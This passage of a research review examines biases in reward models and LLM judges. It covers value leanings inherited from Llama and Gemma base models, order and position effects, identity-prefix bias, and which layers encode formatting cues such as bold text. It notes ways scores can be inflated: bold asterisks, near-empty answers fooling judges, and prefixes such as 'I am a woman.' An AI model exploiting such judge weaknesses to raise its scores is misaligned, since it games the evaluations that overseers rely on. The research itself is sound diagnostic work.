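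The new study replaced hand-picked examples with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The Big Two dictionary covers agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The Moral Foundations Dictionary 2 covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The same ten reward models ranked 263 entries from the Big Two and 2,040 from the moral dictionary as answers to 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

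Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. In rankings for the worst thing, both differences reversed, as expected if the models treat the words as values. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists call medium, so the two families' rankings overlap substantially.

The Llama-based models' "preference for agency" is also only relative to the Gemma-based models. On average, the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33), while the Gemma-based models' included five communion words and no agency words. Christian, Thompson and colleagues expect this difference to appear in language models trained with these scores, since training favours the highest-scoring answers, but they did not train any to test this.

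The results for the moral dictionary were less consistent. For the question about the best thing in the world, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed for the question about the worst thing, where Gemma-based models still ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher than Llama-based models did. A model that valued loyalty would not rank it higher as the worst thing, so the difference for these words looks more like a general tendency to give them high scores, as with the tokens that scored high for both questions.

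### Tracing the difference to the base models

If reward models inherit the difference, it should already be present in the base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues looked at how likely each base model was to produce a given word immediately after the prompt. For 82 nouns from the Big Two list, Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency words higher than Gemma 2 2B did, and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The difference again reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. It appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions trained only to predict text, so it was there before any developer collected preferences for a reward model.

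They also looked for the words that most distinguish the two base models, without relying on a word list. A known result in reinforcement learning makes it possible to treat one language model as the product of training another with some reward. Apart from scaling and a constant, that implicit reward is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. Very rare tokens make this ratio unreliable, because neither model would ever produce them and yet one may give them a probability a thousand times higher. The researchers therefore weighted the log ratio by the average probability:

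score = (p + q)/2 × (log q - log p), where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's.

For example, a word with a probability of 10% in Gemma and 40% in Llama would score 0.25 × log 4, or about 0.35. A word with the same ratio but probabilities 100,000 times smaller would score about 0.0000035. To check the measure, the researchers trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure recovered all ten.

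Among 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score, at 0.50, and "Love" had the second lowest, at -0.39. Only the pair of asterisks that opens bold text scored lower, and Gemma is much more likely to begin an answer with it. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

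### How much preference data removes it?

Published reward models differ in their training data and settings, so Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. They used either the Skywork dataset, which has about 77,000 comparisons, or between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. They scored the whole vocabulary again at regular intervals during training.

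With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first 4,000 steps and then stayed roughly constant. The models had moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one now scored "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, and the Llama-based one scored "families" higher and "decision" lower. The plateau may reflect repeated data rather than a limit on what preference training can do. Each step used 16 comparisons and the training went through the dataset twice, so most steps after the first 4,000 reused comparisons the models had already seen.

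The runs with different amounts of data are better evidence on this point. The source of the data made little difference, but more comparisons reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, and about 100,000 were enough to largely remove it. That is more than the whole Skywork dataset but only about an eighth of the roughly 850,000 comparisons in Unified Feedback.

Two further results suggest that inherited differences can last longer. In an exploratory run, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based model at the largest amount of data. The two GRM models also still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, GRM training includes a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that this term may also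 preserve the base model's leanings. How long an inherited difference lasts therefore seems to depend on the base model and the training method as well as the amount of data.

### Do the results carry over to full answers?

The main objection to both studies is that reward models learn from full replies, and a lone token is unlike anything in that data. The scores might reflect how the network handles odd inputs rather than the values it would apply to an essay. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that even LLM judges, which can write out their reasoning, have given favourable verdicts to near-empty answers. But a failure on odd inputs alone would not explain why Llama-based and Gemma-based models differ in a consistent direction, why the difference reverses with the question, or why the base models show it too.

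Christian, Thompson and colleagues reply that the results hold across 54 wordings of the question and that longer answers show similar patterns. Their evidence on longer answers comes from the 2025 study, which used an algorithm that swaps tokens one at a time to raise or lower the score. Most of the high-scoring answers it found for GRM-Gemma2-2B were ungrammatical and mentioned love or life, or said that the question was subjective. This is only a rough check, because it covers one reward model and does not measure agency or communion.

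The same search suggests that formatting can affect a score more than the choice of word. "LOVE" alone scored 4.56 with GRM-Gemma2-2B, but "LOVE" between two pairs of asterisks scored 9.05. The search picks out extremes, so the usual effect of asterisks is probably smaller. Gemma 2 2B often opens its answers with asterisks, so the reward model may have inherited its preference for them too.

There is also evidence that the base model influences scores for full answers, though it concerns writing style. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank their own base model's answers slightly higher than other reward models do. The tendency remained when they separated the models by training data. That check matters because Fein and colleagues attribute the correlations they found between reward and style to the many Llama, Qwen and Gemma answers in public preference data. The base model and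 the training data may both play a part. Neither study measured whether a Llama-based reward model would favour an essay about freedom over an equally good one about friendship.

LLM judges show a similar preference, and the familiarity of the text statistically accounts for much of it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favoured answers from models of their own family, and that they gave each token in those answers, on average, about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. Controlling for this probability reduced the regression coefficient for family from 0.299 to 0.116, or by 61%. The study does not establish whether the higher probability causes the preference.

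*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that training after the text-prediction stage made models' own writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing as judges. This suggests that a model's verdict doesn't depend only on the words it would have produced itself. Some preference for predictable text may be justified, because text sampled to be improbable is often incoherent.

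### Why reward models can score words they never saw rated

Preference data contain few one-word answers, so a reward model must score most of the vocabulary by generalising. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how this happens in a simplified case where training changes only the reward direction and leaves the rest of the network fixed. After one training example, the score of a new answer changes by an amount proportional to

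(1 - P) × (h_new·h_preferred - h_new·h_rejected).

Here 1 - P is the push described earlier, and each h is the final residual stream for an answer. The new answer gains if its vector resembles the preferred answer's more than the rejected answer's, even if it shares no tokens with either.

This may explain how models inherit values. The vectors come from the base model, so if Llama and Gemma represent "freedom" differently, identical training can raise its score in one and not in the other. The explanation is untested, and the training runs with Llama and Gemma also adjusted weights inside the network. Christian, Thompson and colleagues say that finding out how the inheritance works will require tools for examining the network's internals.

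Razin and colleagues also tested how much scores depend on exact wording. They trained small reward models to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed, then tested them on paraphrases. Standard reward models chose the right paraphrase every time. Implicit reward models, which have no reward direction and score answers by the language model's own log-probabilities, did so in only about 2% of cases. Raising the score of one wording in these models had lowered the scores of other wordings with the same meaning.

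Standard reward models can therefore apply a preference to words they have not seen in training, at least on an easy task. But on ordinary chat data, they too lost some accuracy when GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the answers, so their scores still depend partly on wording.

These results don't show which layers produce a word's effect. The formula uses vectors from the end of the network, after every layer has contributed, and the base models' word probabilities are also final outputs. Layer-by-layer tests of one-word answers would also be hard to interpret, because "Love" and "Freedom" differ in a single embedding. Replacing that embedding would transfer the entire difference in score, whether the network weighs the two values in layer 2 or layer 30.

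## Does it matter what comes first in the text?

Order can affect standard reward models as well as LLM judges that compare two answers. When a prompt lists several options, a reward model's score for choosing one can depend on that option's position in the list.

### Options listed in the prompt

Fein and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions. The prompt listed four options labelled A to D, and the reward model scored short replies that named a letter and repeated the option. The researchers moved the correct option through all four places and measured accuracy in each. In a second test they dropped the letters, wrote the options into a sentence separated by commas, and compared accuracy with the correct option first and last. The results for two of the four question sets, in percentage points, were:

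| Reward model | Spread over A to D, GSM8K | Spread over A to D, MMLU | First-last gap, GSM8K | First-last gap, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 19.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 3.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 0.8 | 24.3 | 1.8 |

The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy over the four places, which would be zero for a model that ignored order. Accuracy about 60 points higher in one place than in the other three would produce DeBERTa's spread of 27.7. Fein and colleagues summarise the range as 2 to 28%, although a few of their detailed figures are lower. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, while the four newer models favoured the first over the last. The gaps in the second test show that the effect doesn't depend on a preference for particular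 letters.

The effect in the newer models is much larger in school mathematics than in MMLU's academic subjects, probably because the reply to a mathematics problem is a number with no working, which gives the model little else to judge. Fein and colleagues concede that multiple-choice questions are rare in the training of reward models, so these figures may overstate the effect on ordinary chat.

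### Which of two answers comes first

Researchers usually test a judge for order effects by asking for each verdict twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the swap changes which answer wins. It is 0% for a judge that ignores order and 100% for one that always picks the answer in the same position.

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, used three small Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B as judges and measured how often their verdicts flipped when the two answers swapped places. The flip rates ranged from 31.5% to 50.4% on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark for LLM judges, and from 17.2% to 37.9% on 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench, another benchmark. The judges ran with randomness switched off, and repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdict, while swapping the answers changed between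 19 and 47. The flips therefore don't seem to come from random verdicts, although coin tosses would also produce a flip rate of 50%. Flips don't prove that a judge generally prefers one position, since it may favour whichever answer comes first in one pair and whichever comes second in another.

Larger judges also change their verdicts when the order of the two options is swapped. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Each judge compared 1,200 pairs and could not declare a tie. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), verdicts on 1,120 pairs were inconsistent in 25.3% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

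The position a judge favours depends on the judge and the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on pairs of summaries, showing each pair in both orders. Among the 908 pairs where order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict, it chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 and whichever came first both times in only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, in 273 of 329 such pairs. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. That sample is small, but the contrast makes it risky to correct a judge for a bias measured on a different task.

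Order matters most when the answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that judges trained to reason at length were less affected by order on factual questions than on comparisons based on human preference. Order can also affect which answer best-of-N sampling keeps. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), swapping the order of the criteria in a judge's instructions changed the top-ranked candidate on 15 to 41% of prompts.

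Some recent models show only small effects. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), listing an option first made models only 2.1 percentage points more likely to choose it in the initial screening. The main exception was gpt-5-mini, whose answers shifted by up to 23.3 points depending on the order of the options.

### Order and labels in moral questions

Moral questionnaires have the same weakness. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) gave language models a questionnaire on utilitarianism with six variants of the instructions, and the answers differed significantly between variants. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) ran a questionnaire with the answer scale numbered from low to high and then from high to low. The two runs could give different moral profiles. The researchers couldn't tell which was closer to the model's actual profile, so they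 reported the midpoint.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated the effect of answer order from the other causes of such shifts. The study put 20 moral dilemmas to ten frontier models in 23 configurations, for a total of 1.35 million trials. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others asked whether it opposed that action. Each version listed either "yes" or "no" first. A consistent model that approves of the action answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

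Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off mostly said "no" to both. With "yes" listed first, it endorsed the course of action 91 percentage points less often when the question used "approve" than when it used "oppose". Huang splits this difference into two parts:

position effect = (difference with "yes" first - difference with "no" first) / 2

word effect = (difference with "yes" first + difference with "no" first) / 2.

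The published results are -0.21 for position and -0.70 for the word, which implies a difference of -0.49 with "no" first. The model therefore tended to choose whatever came last, but its preference for the word "no" was more than three times as strong. The exact sizes are uncertain because Huang could not decode all of this model's answers.

The effects were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, and close to zero where it had a firm position. A model can therefore look unbiased because it already had firm positions on the questions tested. Reasoning reduced the effects in some cases. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the bias towards the last option from 0.13 to 0.02, but the answer word still influenced the model's choices.

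*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) had models judge which of two wrongs was worse and presented every pair in both orders. People's moral judgments also shift with the order of scenarios, as the paper points out. It is not yet known whether models are more sensitive to order than people are.

### How small preferences for a position build up

Part of the explanation may lie in the architecture. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, start from the causal mask, the rule that lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over everything it can see:

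1. After one layer, the last position draws a third of its information from each token.
2. In the second layer, it attends to the same three positions, but the middle one now contains a half share of the first token. The first token's total share at the last position rises to 61%.
3. After the third layer, the share is 79%.

Wu and colleagues prove that in a network made only of attention layers, with certain bounds on the weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. Real models don't behave this way, largely because the residual stream preserves information from the end of the text. If every position in the example keeps half its content at each layer, the shares after three layers are 45%, 25% and 30%, so the first and last tokens both have more influence than the middle one.

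Position encodings, which give the attention mechanism the distance between tokens, can add a pull towards recent text. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combined all three forces and compared each token's predicted share of influence on the output with its measured influence. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average discrepancy was 0.09, compared with 0.62 when the theory left out the residual stream.

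But if the first answer has more influence on a verdict and is a bad answer, its position could count against it. The architecture alone also can't explain why GPT-4o-mini favours the first answer on one task and the second on another. DeBERTa is also hard to explain this way, because it has no causal mask and yet showed the strongest bias of the five reward models. *Maya a1* (2026) notes that models of this type can learn a shortcut from training data in which the correct option appears more often in some positions than in others. Attention patterns are an uncertain guide too, because in *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models choosing from long lists kept favouring early options even though their attention patterns varied widely.

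In this theory's example, the first token has no advantage after one layer and gains one only as layers accumulate, so the theory does not make order an early-layer effect. The experiments on trained models don't show which layers produce the effect either. Shaik and colleagues could predict flips from the residual stream just before the verdict, with a score of 0.62 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, but they did not test whether the judge used that information. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias in some reward models by removing position-related directions from the final residual stream. This shows that the information reaches the end of the network, but not which layer put it there. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined seven biases in LLM judges, not including order, and found the clearest separation between biased and normal inputs in middle to late layers.

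### A sentence at the start of an answer

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short statements of identity to the start of otherwise identical answers. One of their reward models, built on Llama 2 7B, was trained on upvotes from a legal advice forum. It preferred an answer that began "I am a woman." to the same answer without that sentence in 98.8% of cases, and to the same answer beginning "I am a man." in 90.5%.

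The preference also sometimes overrode differences in quality. The model normally picked the answer with more upvotes 79% of the time. That rate fell by 18 percentage points when only the answer with fewer upvotes began with "I am a woman.", and by 15 points when only that answer began with "I am black."

Kumar and colleagues trace the bias mainly to the preference data. The base models preferred different prefixes before training on this data but favoured the same ones afterwards. By contrast, reward models inherited their leanings towards agency and communion from their base models. Reward models trained on Anthropic's machine-written replies preferred answers with no prefix, perhaps because a chatbot that claims to be a woman looks out of place. Adding random prefixes to the training data made accuracy depend much less on the prefixes.

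Kumar and colleagues did not test the same sentences at the end of the answer, so these results don't show that the start has a special effect. The sentences are more than surface cues, since they make a claim about the writer. But they don't address the quality of the legal advice, so a preference of 98.8% is hard to defend.

### How much can a reward model learn from half an answer?

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut the ends off both answers in each training pair and trained reward models on what remained. They used a small base model, Gemma 2B, and tested the results on RewardBench. Accuracies (in %) were:

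| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Training on half of each answer matched or nearly matched training on full answers overall, and with the RLHFlow data it did better. Accuracy fell on some tasks, however. With the Skywork data cut to 40%, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.0% on reasoning but fell from 80.7% to 70.4% on ordinary chat. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, models trained on the first tenth of each answer averaged 70.5%, compared with 88% for full answers and 50% for guessing. The first tenth therefore gave a little over half of the improvement over guessing that full answers gave.

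Qi and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that the opening is often sufficient, which is weaker than their conclusion that the preference signal is concentrated in the early tokens. Good answers tend to be good throughout, so training on the second half might have worked as well, but the experiment compared openings only with full answers. Cutting by percentage also preserves the answers' relative lengths, so a model could still learn to prefer longer answers. If one answer is twice as long as the other, its first 40% is also twice as long.

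In any case, the findings concern early tokens and not early layers.

### What swapping and averaging can repair

Suppose a judge prefers answer A to answer B by an amount q, apart from any effect of order, and favours whichever answer comes first by an amount p. Its total preference for A is q + p when A comes first and q - p when B does. Averaging the two cancels p and leaves q. This is exact only if p is the same in both orders, which may not be true if, for example, a long first answer makes the judge neglect the second.

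Many judges output only a winner. If the position effect p is larger than the difference in quality, each answer wins once when the order is swapped, and the average is a tie. Swapping would leave Qwen3-1.7B without a winner on half of the JudgeBench pairs and would take twice as many runs. Averaging has a similar drawback in questionnaires, where a midpoint can mean that the model is neutral or that it gave opposite answers in the two runs.

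Scoring each pair in both orders cancels the effect of order, but not the effects of cues that move with the answer, such as its length or bold text. Kumar and colleagues scored every pair this way, so the preference for "I am a woman." remained after the order effect had cancelled.

Some effects of the question format also remain. Once Huang had balanced the order of "yes" and "no", the words themselves had almost no effect on GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning switched off. But when neutral labels such as A and B replaced them, the model showed a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, regardless of its label or position. Huang's alternative is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify the statement. Two classifiers from different developers agreed on 99.3% of the statements, and the resulting positions correlated at 0.87 with ratings the models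 had given on numerical scales.

A verdict that stays the same when the order is swapped can still be wrong. Shaik and colleagues tested four judges on JudgeBench, and on the pairs where order made no difference, the judges agreed with the reference answer only 60 to 69% of the time.

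## In which layers are surface cues encoded?

No experiment has yet traced order effects to particular layers, but two studies from 2026 looked for the layers that encode length and formatting. Shinoda and colleagues searched two reward models for single neurons that track a surface cue. Sun and colleagues searched six for sparse autoencoder features that respond to Markdown. Both studies found most of these neurons and features in the first few layers. How much these findings explain the models' judgments depends on how the searches worked and what they left out.

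### Neurons that track a cue

Shinoda and colleagues measured five cues in each answer:

- Length: the number of characters.
- Paragraphs: the number of double line breaks.
- Overlap: the share of the answer's tokens that also occur in the prompt.
- Exclamation marks: how many there are.
- Bold text: the number of double asterisks.

They ran 500 examples from RewardBench through FsfairX and a GRM model built on Gemma 2 2B, and recorded each neuron's activation at the last token. "Neuron" here includes single outputs of the weight matrices in both attention and the MLP, so FsfairX has about 2.2 million neurons and the GRM model about 1.2 million. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each neuron's activation and each cue. It is 1 if the activation always rises with the cue, -1 if it always falls, and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

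For each cue, Shinoda and colleagues took the 500 neurons with the highest correlations and the 500 with the lowest. These 1,000 neurons cluster in the early layers for most cues in both models. An even spread would put about 31 of them in each of FsfairX's 32 layers and 38 in each of the GRM model's 26. The researchers name one exception, overlap in FsfairX. They show the clustering in histograms and do not define how many layers count as early.

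With so many neurons and so few examples, chance alone would give more than a thousand of FsfairX's neurons a correlation above 0.1. But these accidental correlations would be scattered over all the layers, so they can't explain the clustering.

Most of the neurons that track length are in the query projections, the part of attention used at each position to select information from the earlier text. Shinoda and colleagues consider this reasonable because, at the last token, only the query can attend to the whole text. That explanation is incomplete because the network computes each query from what the last position already contains. In the first layer, this is only the last token, which is the same after a long answer as after a short one. A query can track length only after an earlier attention sublayer has brought information about length to the last position.

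Averaging is one simple way for a network to encode text length. If attention spreads evenly over n tokens, the first token gets a share of 1/n, which is 1% in a text of 100 tokens and 0.2% in a text of 500. A network can therefore estimate length in its early layers, even though no single token contains that information.

For the other cues, many of the neurons lie in the up and gate projections, the two matrices with which the MLP reads the residual stream. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that these may capture token-level cues. Overlap isn't a token-level cue, because it depends on comparing the answer with the prompt. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that FsfairX treats overlap differently because its training data included summaries, which naturally repeat many words from their prompts. The early overlap neurons in the GRM model might partly be length neurons, because overlap is divided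 by the answer's length and so could correlate with anything that tracks length.

The same problem affects the other cues, because the 500 examples are ordinary answers rather than matched pairs. Long answers tend to have more paragraphs and more bold text, and lists and headings are more common for some subjects than others. A neuron that responds to travel tips could correlate with bold text even if it doesn't respond to the asterisks that mark it.

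The evidence on bold text is especially limited. When Shinoda and colleagues tested their models on the rest of RewardBench, the accuracies were all multiples of 2% for comparisons where the better answer had more bold text, and all multiples of a third where it had less. This suggests that, out of more than 2,000 comparisons, about 50 were of the first kind and 3 of the second. If the 500 examples have the same mix, only about a dozen contain answers that differ in bold text.

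A search for single neurons can also miss information spread across many neurons. A late layer might represent the length of an answer as a direction involving thousands of neurons, none of which correlates strongly with length by itself. This is quite likely, since the residual stream carries the outputs of early layers forward. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the models capture these cues through "shallow feature transformations rather than deeper semantic processing". Their map supports this for the individual neurons that track the cues most clearly, but testing whether the cues fade in later layers would require training a probe on all the activations of each layer.

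### Features that respond to Markdown

Sun and colleagues avoided correlated cues by using matched pairs. They had GPT-4.1 mini write questions with Markdown answers about programming, mathematics, reasoning and everyday topics, then strip the markup without changing a word. In an answer about planning a surprise party, for example, the advice to send invitations early lost its bullet point and asterisks. After removing near-duplicates and pairs with faulty markup, they kept 125 pairs per subject, or 500 in total.

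They then used sparse autoencoders to look for differences inside the network. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) had trained these autoencoders on the base model Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector as a sum of learned directions, called features. Sun and colleagues used autoencoders with 131,072 features for the residual stream after each layer, of which roughly 50 are active at a typical token. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a punctuation mark.

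For each answer, Sun and colleagues averaged every feature's activation over all ordinary tokens. They subtracted the average for the plain version from the average for the Markdown version, which gave 500 differences per feature. A useful feature should respond strongly to Markdown and do so consistently, so they ranked features by

score = m / (v + ε).

Here m is the mean of the 500 differences and v is their variance, each rescaled between 0 and 1 across all the layers searched. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Without the rescaling and ε, a feature with a mean difference of 0.4 and a variance of 0.1 scores 4, while one with a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.5 scores only 1.2 because its response is less consistent.

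Most of the 100 highest-scoring features lie in layers 1 to 3 in the two models shown in the main text, and in layers 0 to 3 in the other four. Sun and colleagues number the layers from 0, so layers 0 to 3 are the first four of 32.

One of the highest-ranked features, number 10175 in layer 3, responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text. The passages that activate it most include an article introducing an app's marketing team and estate agents' descriptions of houses. These subjects have little in common, which is good evidence that the feature tracks the markers. GPT-4o-mini, working from such passages, described the feature as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". That description also fits, because people use bold text to highlight key features.

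Other features also mix markup with content. One in layer 1 responds to headings and code blocks, mostly in instructions for installing software. A simpler feature in layer 0 responds to double asterisks wherever they occur, including where a writer used them to separate paragraphs. These examples suggest that the network may already add some context to the raw symbols within the first four layers.

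The choice of features was fairly stable. With 1,000 pairs instead of 500, nine of the top ten features for the Skywork model stayed the same, and with pairs taken from RM-Bench, seven did, but with only 50 pairs, three did.

The agreement between the six models is weaker support than it may seem, because all six descend from Llama 3.1 8B, and two of them, QRM and URM, also descend from versions of the Skywork reward model. Sun and colleagues attribute the shared features to the architecture, but the shared starting weights would explain the similarity just as well. Shinoda and colleagues provide more independent support, because one of their two models was built on Gemma.

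The scoring formula may also favour early layers. If every activation of the first feature in the example doubled, its mean difference would double to 0.8 but its variance would quadruple to 0.4, so its score would fall from 4 to 2. Activations in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer, which would lower the scores of features in later layers. Rescaling across all layers together doesn't correct for this. Repeating the ranking with each feature's differences divided by its typical activation would show how much this growth affects the results.

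Averaging over tokens also makes the method good at finding features that respond to the markup itself but poor at finding what reaches the end of the text. A feature that responds to asterisks is almost certain to differ between the two versions, since only one of them contains asterisks. A feature that indicates, only at the last token, that the whole answer was well formatted would barely change an average over several hundred tokens, even though the score is computed from that token.

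Shinoda and colleagues measured only the last token, and their results suggest that some trace of markup reaches that position in early layers. This complements the other study, which suggests that the network detects markup within a few layers.

### The layers that SteerRM did not search

Sun and colleagues looked for features only in layers 0 to 9, less than a third of the network. Most of the 100 best-scoring features came from the first four of those layers, but this doesn't show that early layers contain more information about formatting than layers 10 to 31.

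Sun and colleagues stopped at layer 9 because their autoencoders reconstructed later layers poorly. They tested this by replacing the Skywork reward model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, one layer at a time. In layers 0 to 9, the squared error stayed below 0.0041 and the score changed by 0.65 to 1.14 points. From layer 10 onwards, the error grew by orders of magnitude, the changes in score became erratic, and the number of active features fluctuated sharply. Even the early reconstructions are imperfect, because a one-point change is sizeable compared with the average gap of 6.4 points that Nadaf found between two answers using a later version of this model. But if both answers' scores shift in the same direction, the gap between them may change much less.

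It is doubtful that the later layers reconstruct poorly because reward-model training has moved them away from the base model, as Sun and colleagues think. In their appendix, they ran the same autoencoders on the base model, on which the autoencoders had been trained, and found that the errors and the numbers of active features closely matched those on the reward model.

The earlier tests by He and colleagues make the failure more puzzling. They applied the autoencoders to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of the base model that Meta had trained to follow instructions, and found no significant loss of quality in any layer except the last. Replacing the activations at layer 15 with reconstructed ones raised the model's prediction error by 0.090, compared with 0.162 for the base model. Layer 15 is well inside the range that Sun and colleagues excluded. The two groups may have gotten different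 results because they ran their tests differently.

The kind of token included can make a large difference. *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) found that autoencoders trained on a base model failed on tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker that opens every text. These tokens accounted for less than 1% of the activations, but the errors they caused spread through the rest of the network. It is unclear whether anything similar happened with the Skywork model.

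The neuron search covered every layer of both models, so the evidence for early encoding doesn't depend on SteerRM alone. But the later layers have been searched only for single neurons, and this method is the most likely to miss information spread across many neurons.

### Would ordinary words appear early too?

Words such as "chlorophyll" enter the network at the same point as asterisks, so any property that a network can read from individual tokens should be detectable early, whether it concerns style or substance. To show that surface cues are special, a study would need a control with content words. It could take 500 pairs of answers that differ in one content word, rank the autoencoder features with the same formula, and compare the layers of the top features with those found for formatting. If the top features for content words were also mostly in layers 1 to 3, the early position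 of the formatting features would reflect how language models read text in general. If they were in clearly later layers, that would be some reason to call formatting shallow in comparison.

Neither Shinoda and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues ran such a control, and no one appears to have published one for reward models that score text. Research on ordinary language models gives some idea of the likely result.

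Many words reach the network in pieces, which it has to combine before it can use the word's meaning. To study where this happens, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and split them in two. They then compared the model's vectors for the split and intact words near the end of the network. The model reconstructed "poor" well from "po" and "or" (similarity 0.91), but reconstructed "error" badly from "err" and "or" (0.48).

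Busigin and Pinter then copied the output of one component at a time from a successful run into a failed one. In pairs like these two, which share their second piece, copying the attention output from layer 1 moved the result 53% of the way towards the successful word. No other component had as large an effect. The same swap between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", which have no word to assemble, moved the result only about 6% of the way. In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", the MLP in layer 1 had the largest effect, also 53%. Attention thus brings in information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second.

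Busigin and Pinter also count layers from 0, so most of this happens in the second layer of Llama 2 7B. Of twelve models, those that use rotary position encodings, as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 do, took one to five layers to assemble words. This therefore seems to happen at about the depth where Sun and colleagues found their formatting features. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposed that word assembly is the first of four stages in a language model's processing, but warned that the stages overlap.

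In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest thing to a baseline for the autoencoder search. They trained autoencoders on several layers of the Pythia models, a family of open language models built for research, and measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in early layers tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while activations in later layers were spread over more tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. A search for features tied to one symbol would therefore probably lead to early layers even in a model not trained to judge answers.

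Heap and colleagues also replaced the models' weights with random numbers. The autoencoders still found features tied to single tokens, and these did not become more complex in later layers. An untrained network passes on enough of its input for an autoencoder to recover individual tokens. A feature that responds to double asterisks in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about bold text, and weaker evidence that it has learned to prefer it.

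The same reasoning applies to the one-word answers that Christian and colleagues studied. "Freedom" and "love" are single tokens, so a search like SteerRM's would probably find features for them in early layers. That wouldn't show that the models' leanings towards agency or communion are matters of style, because early layers can encode words that express values as well as formatting such as asterisks.

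A second control could use a property that no single token reveals, such as whether an answer is correct. Of the five cues, overlap with the prompt is closest to such a property, and it is the only one that did not cluster early in FsfairX. This would be expected if depth reflects how much text the network has to compare. But overlap did cluster early in the GRM model, and one exception across two models is weak evidence.

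### Tracking a cue and moving the score

Neither search used the reward to select neurons or features, so both would pick out a detector for double asterisks even in a reward model whose scores did not depend on bold text. In a separate experiment, suppressing the selected components did change some verdicts.

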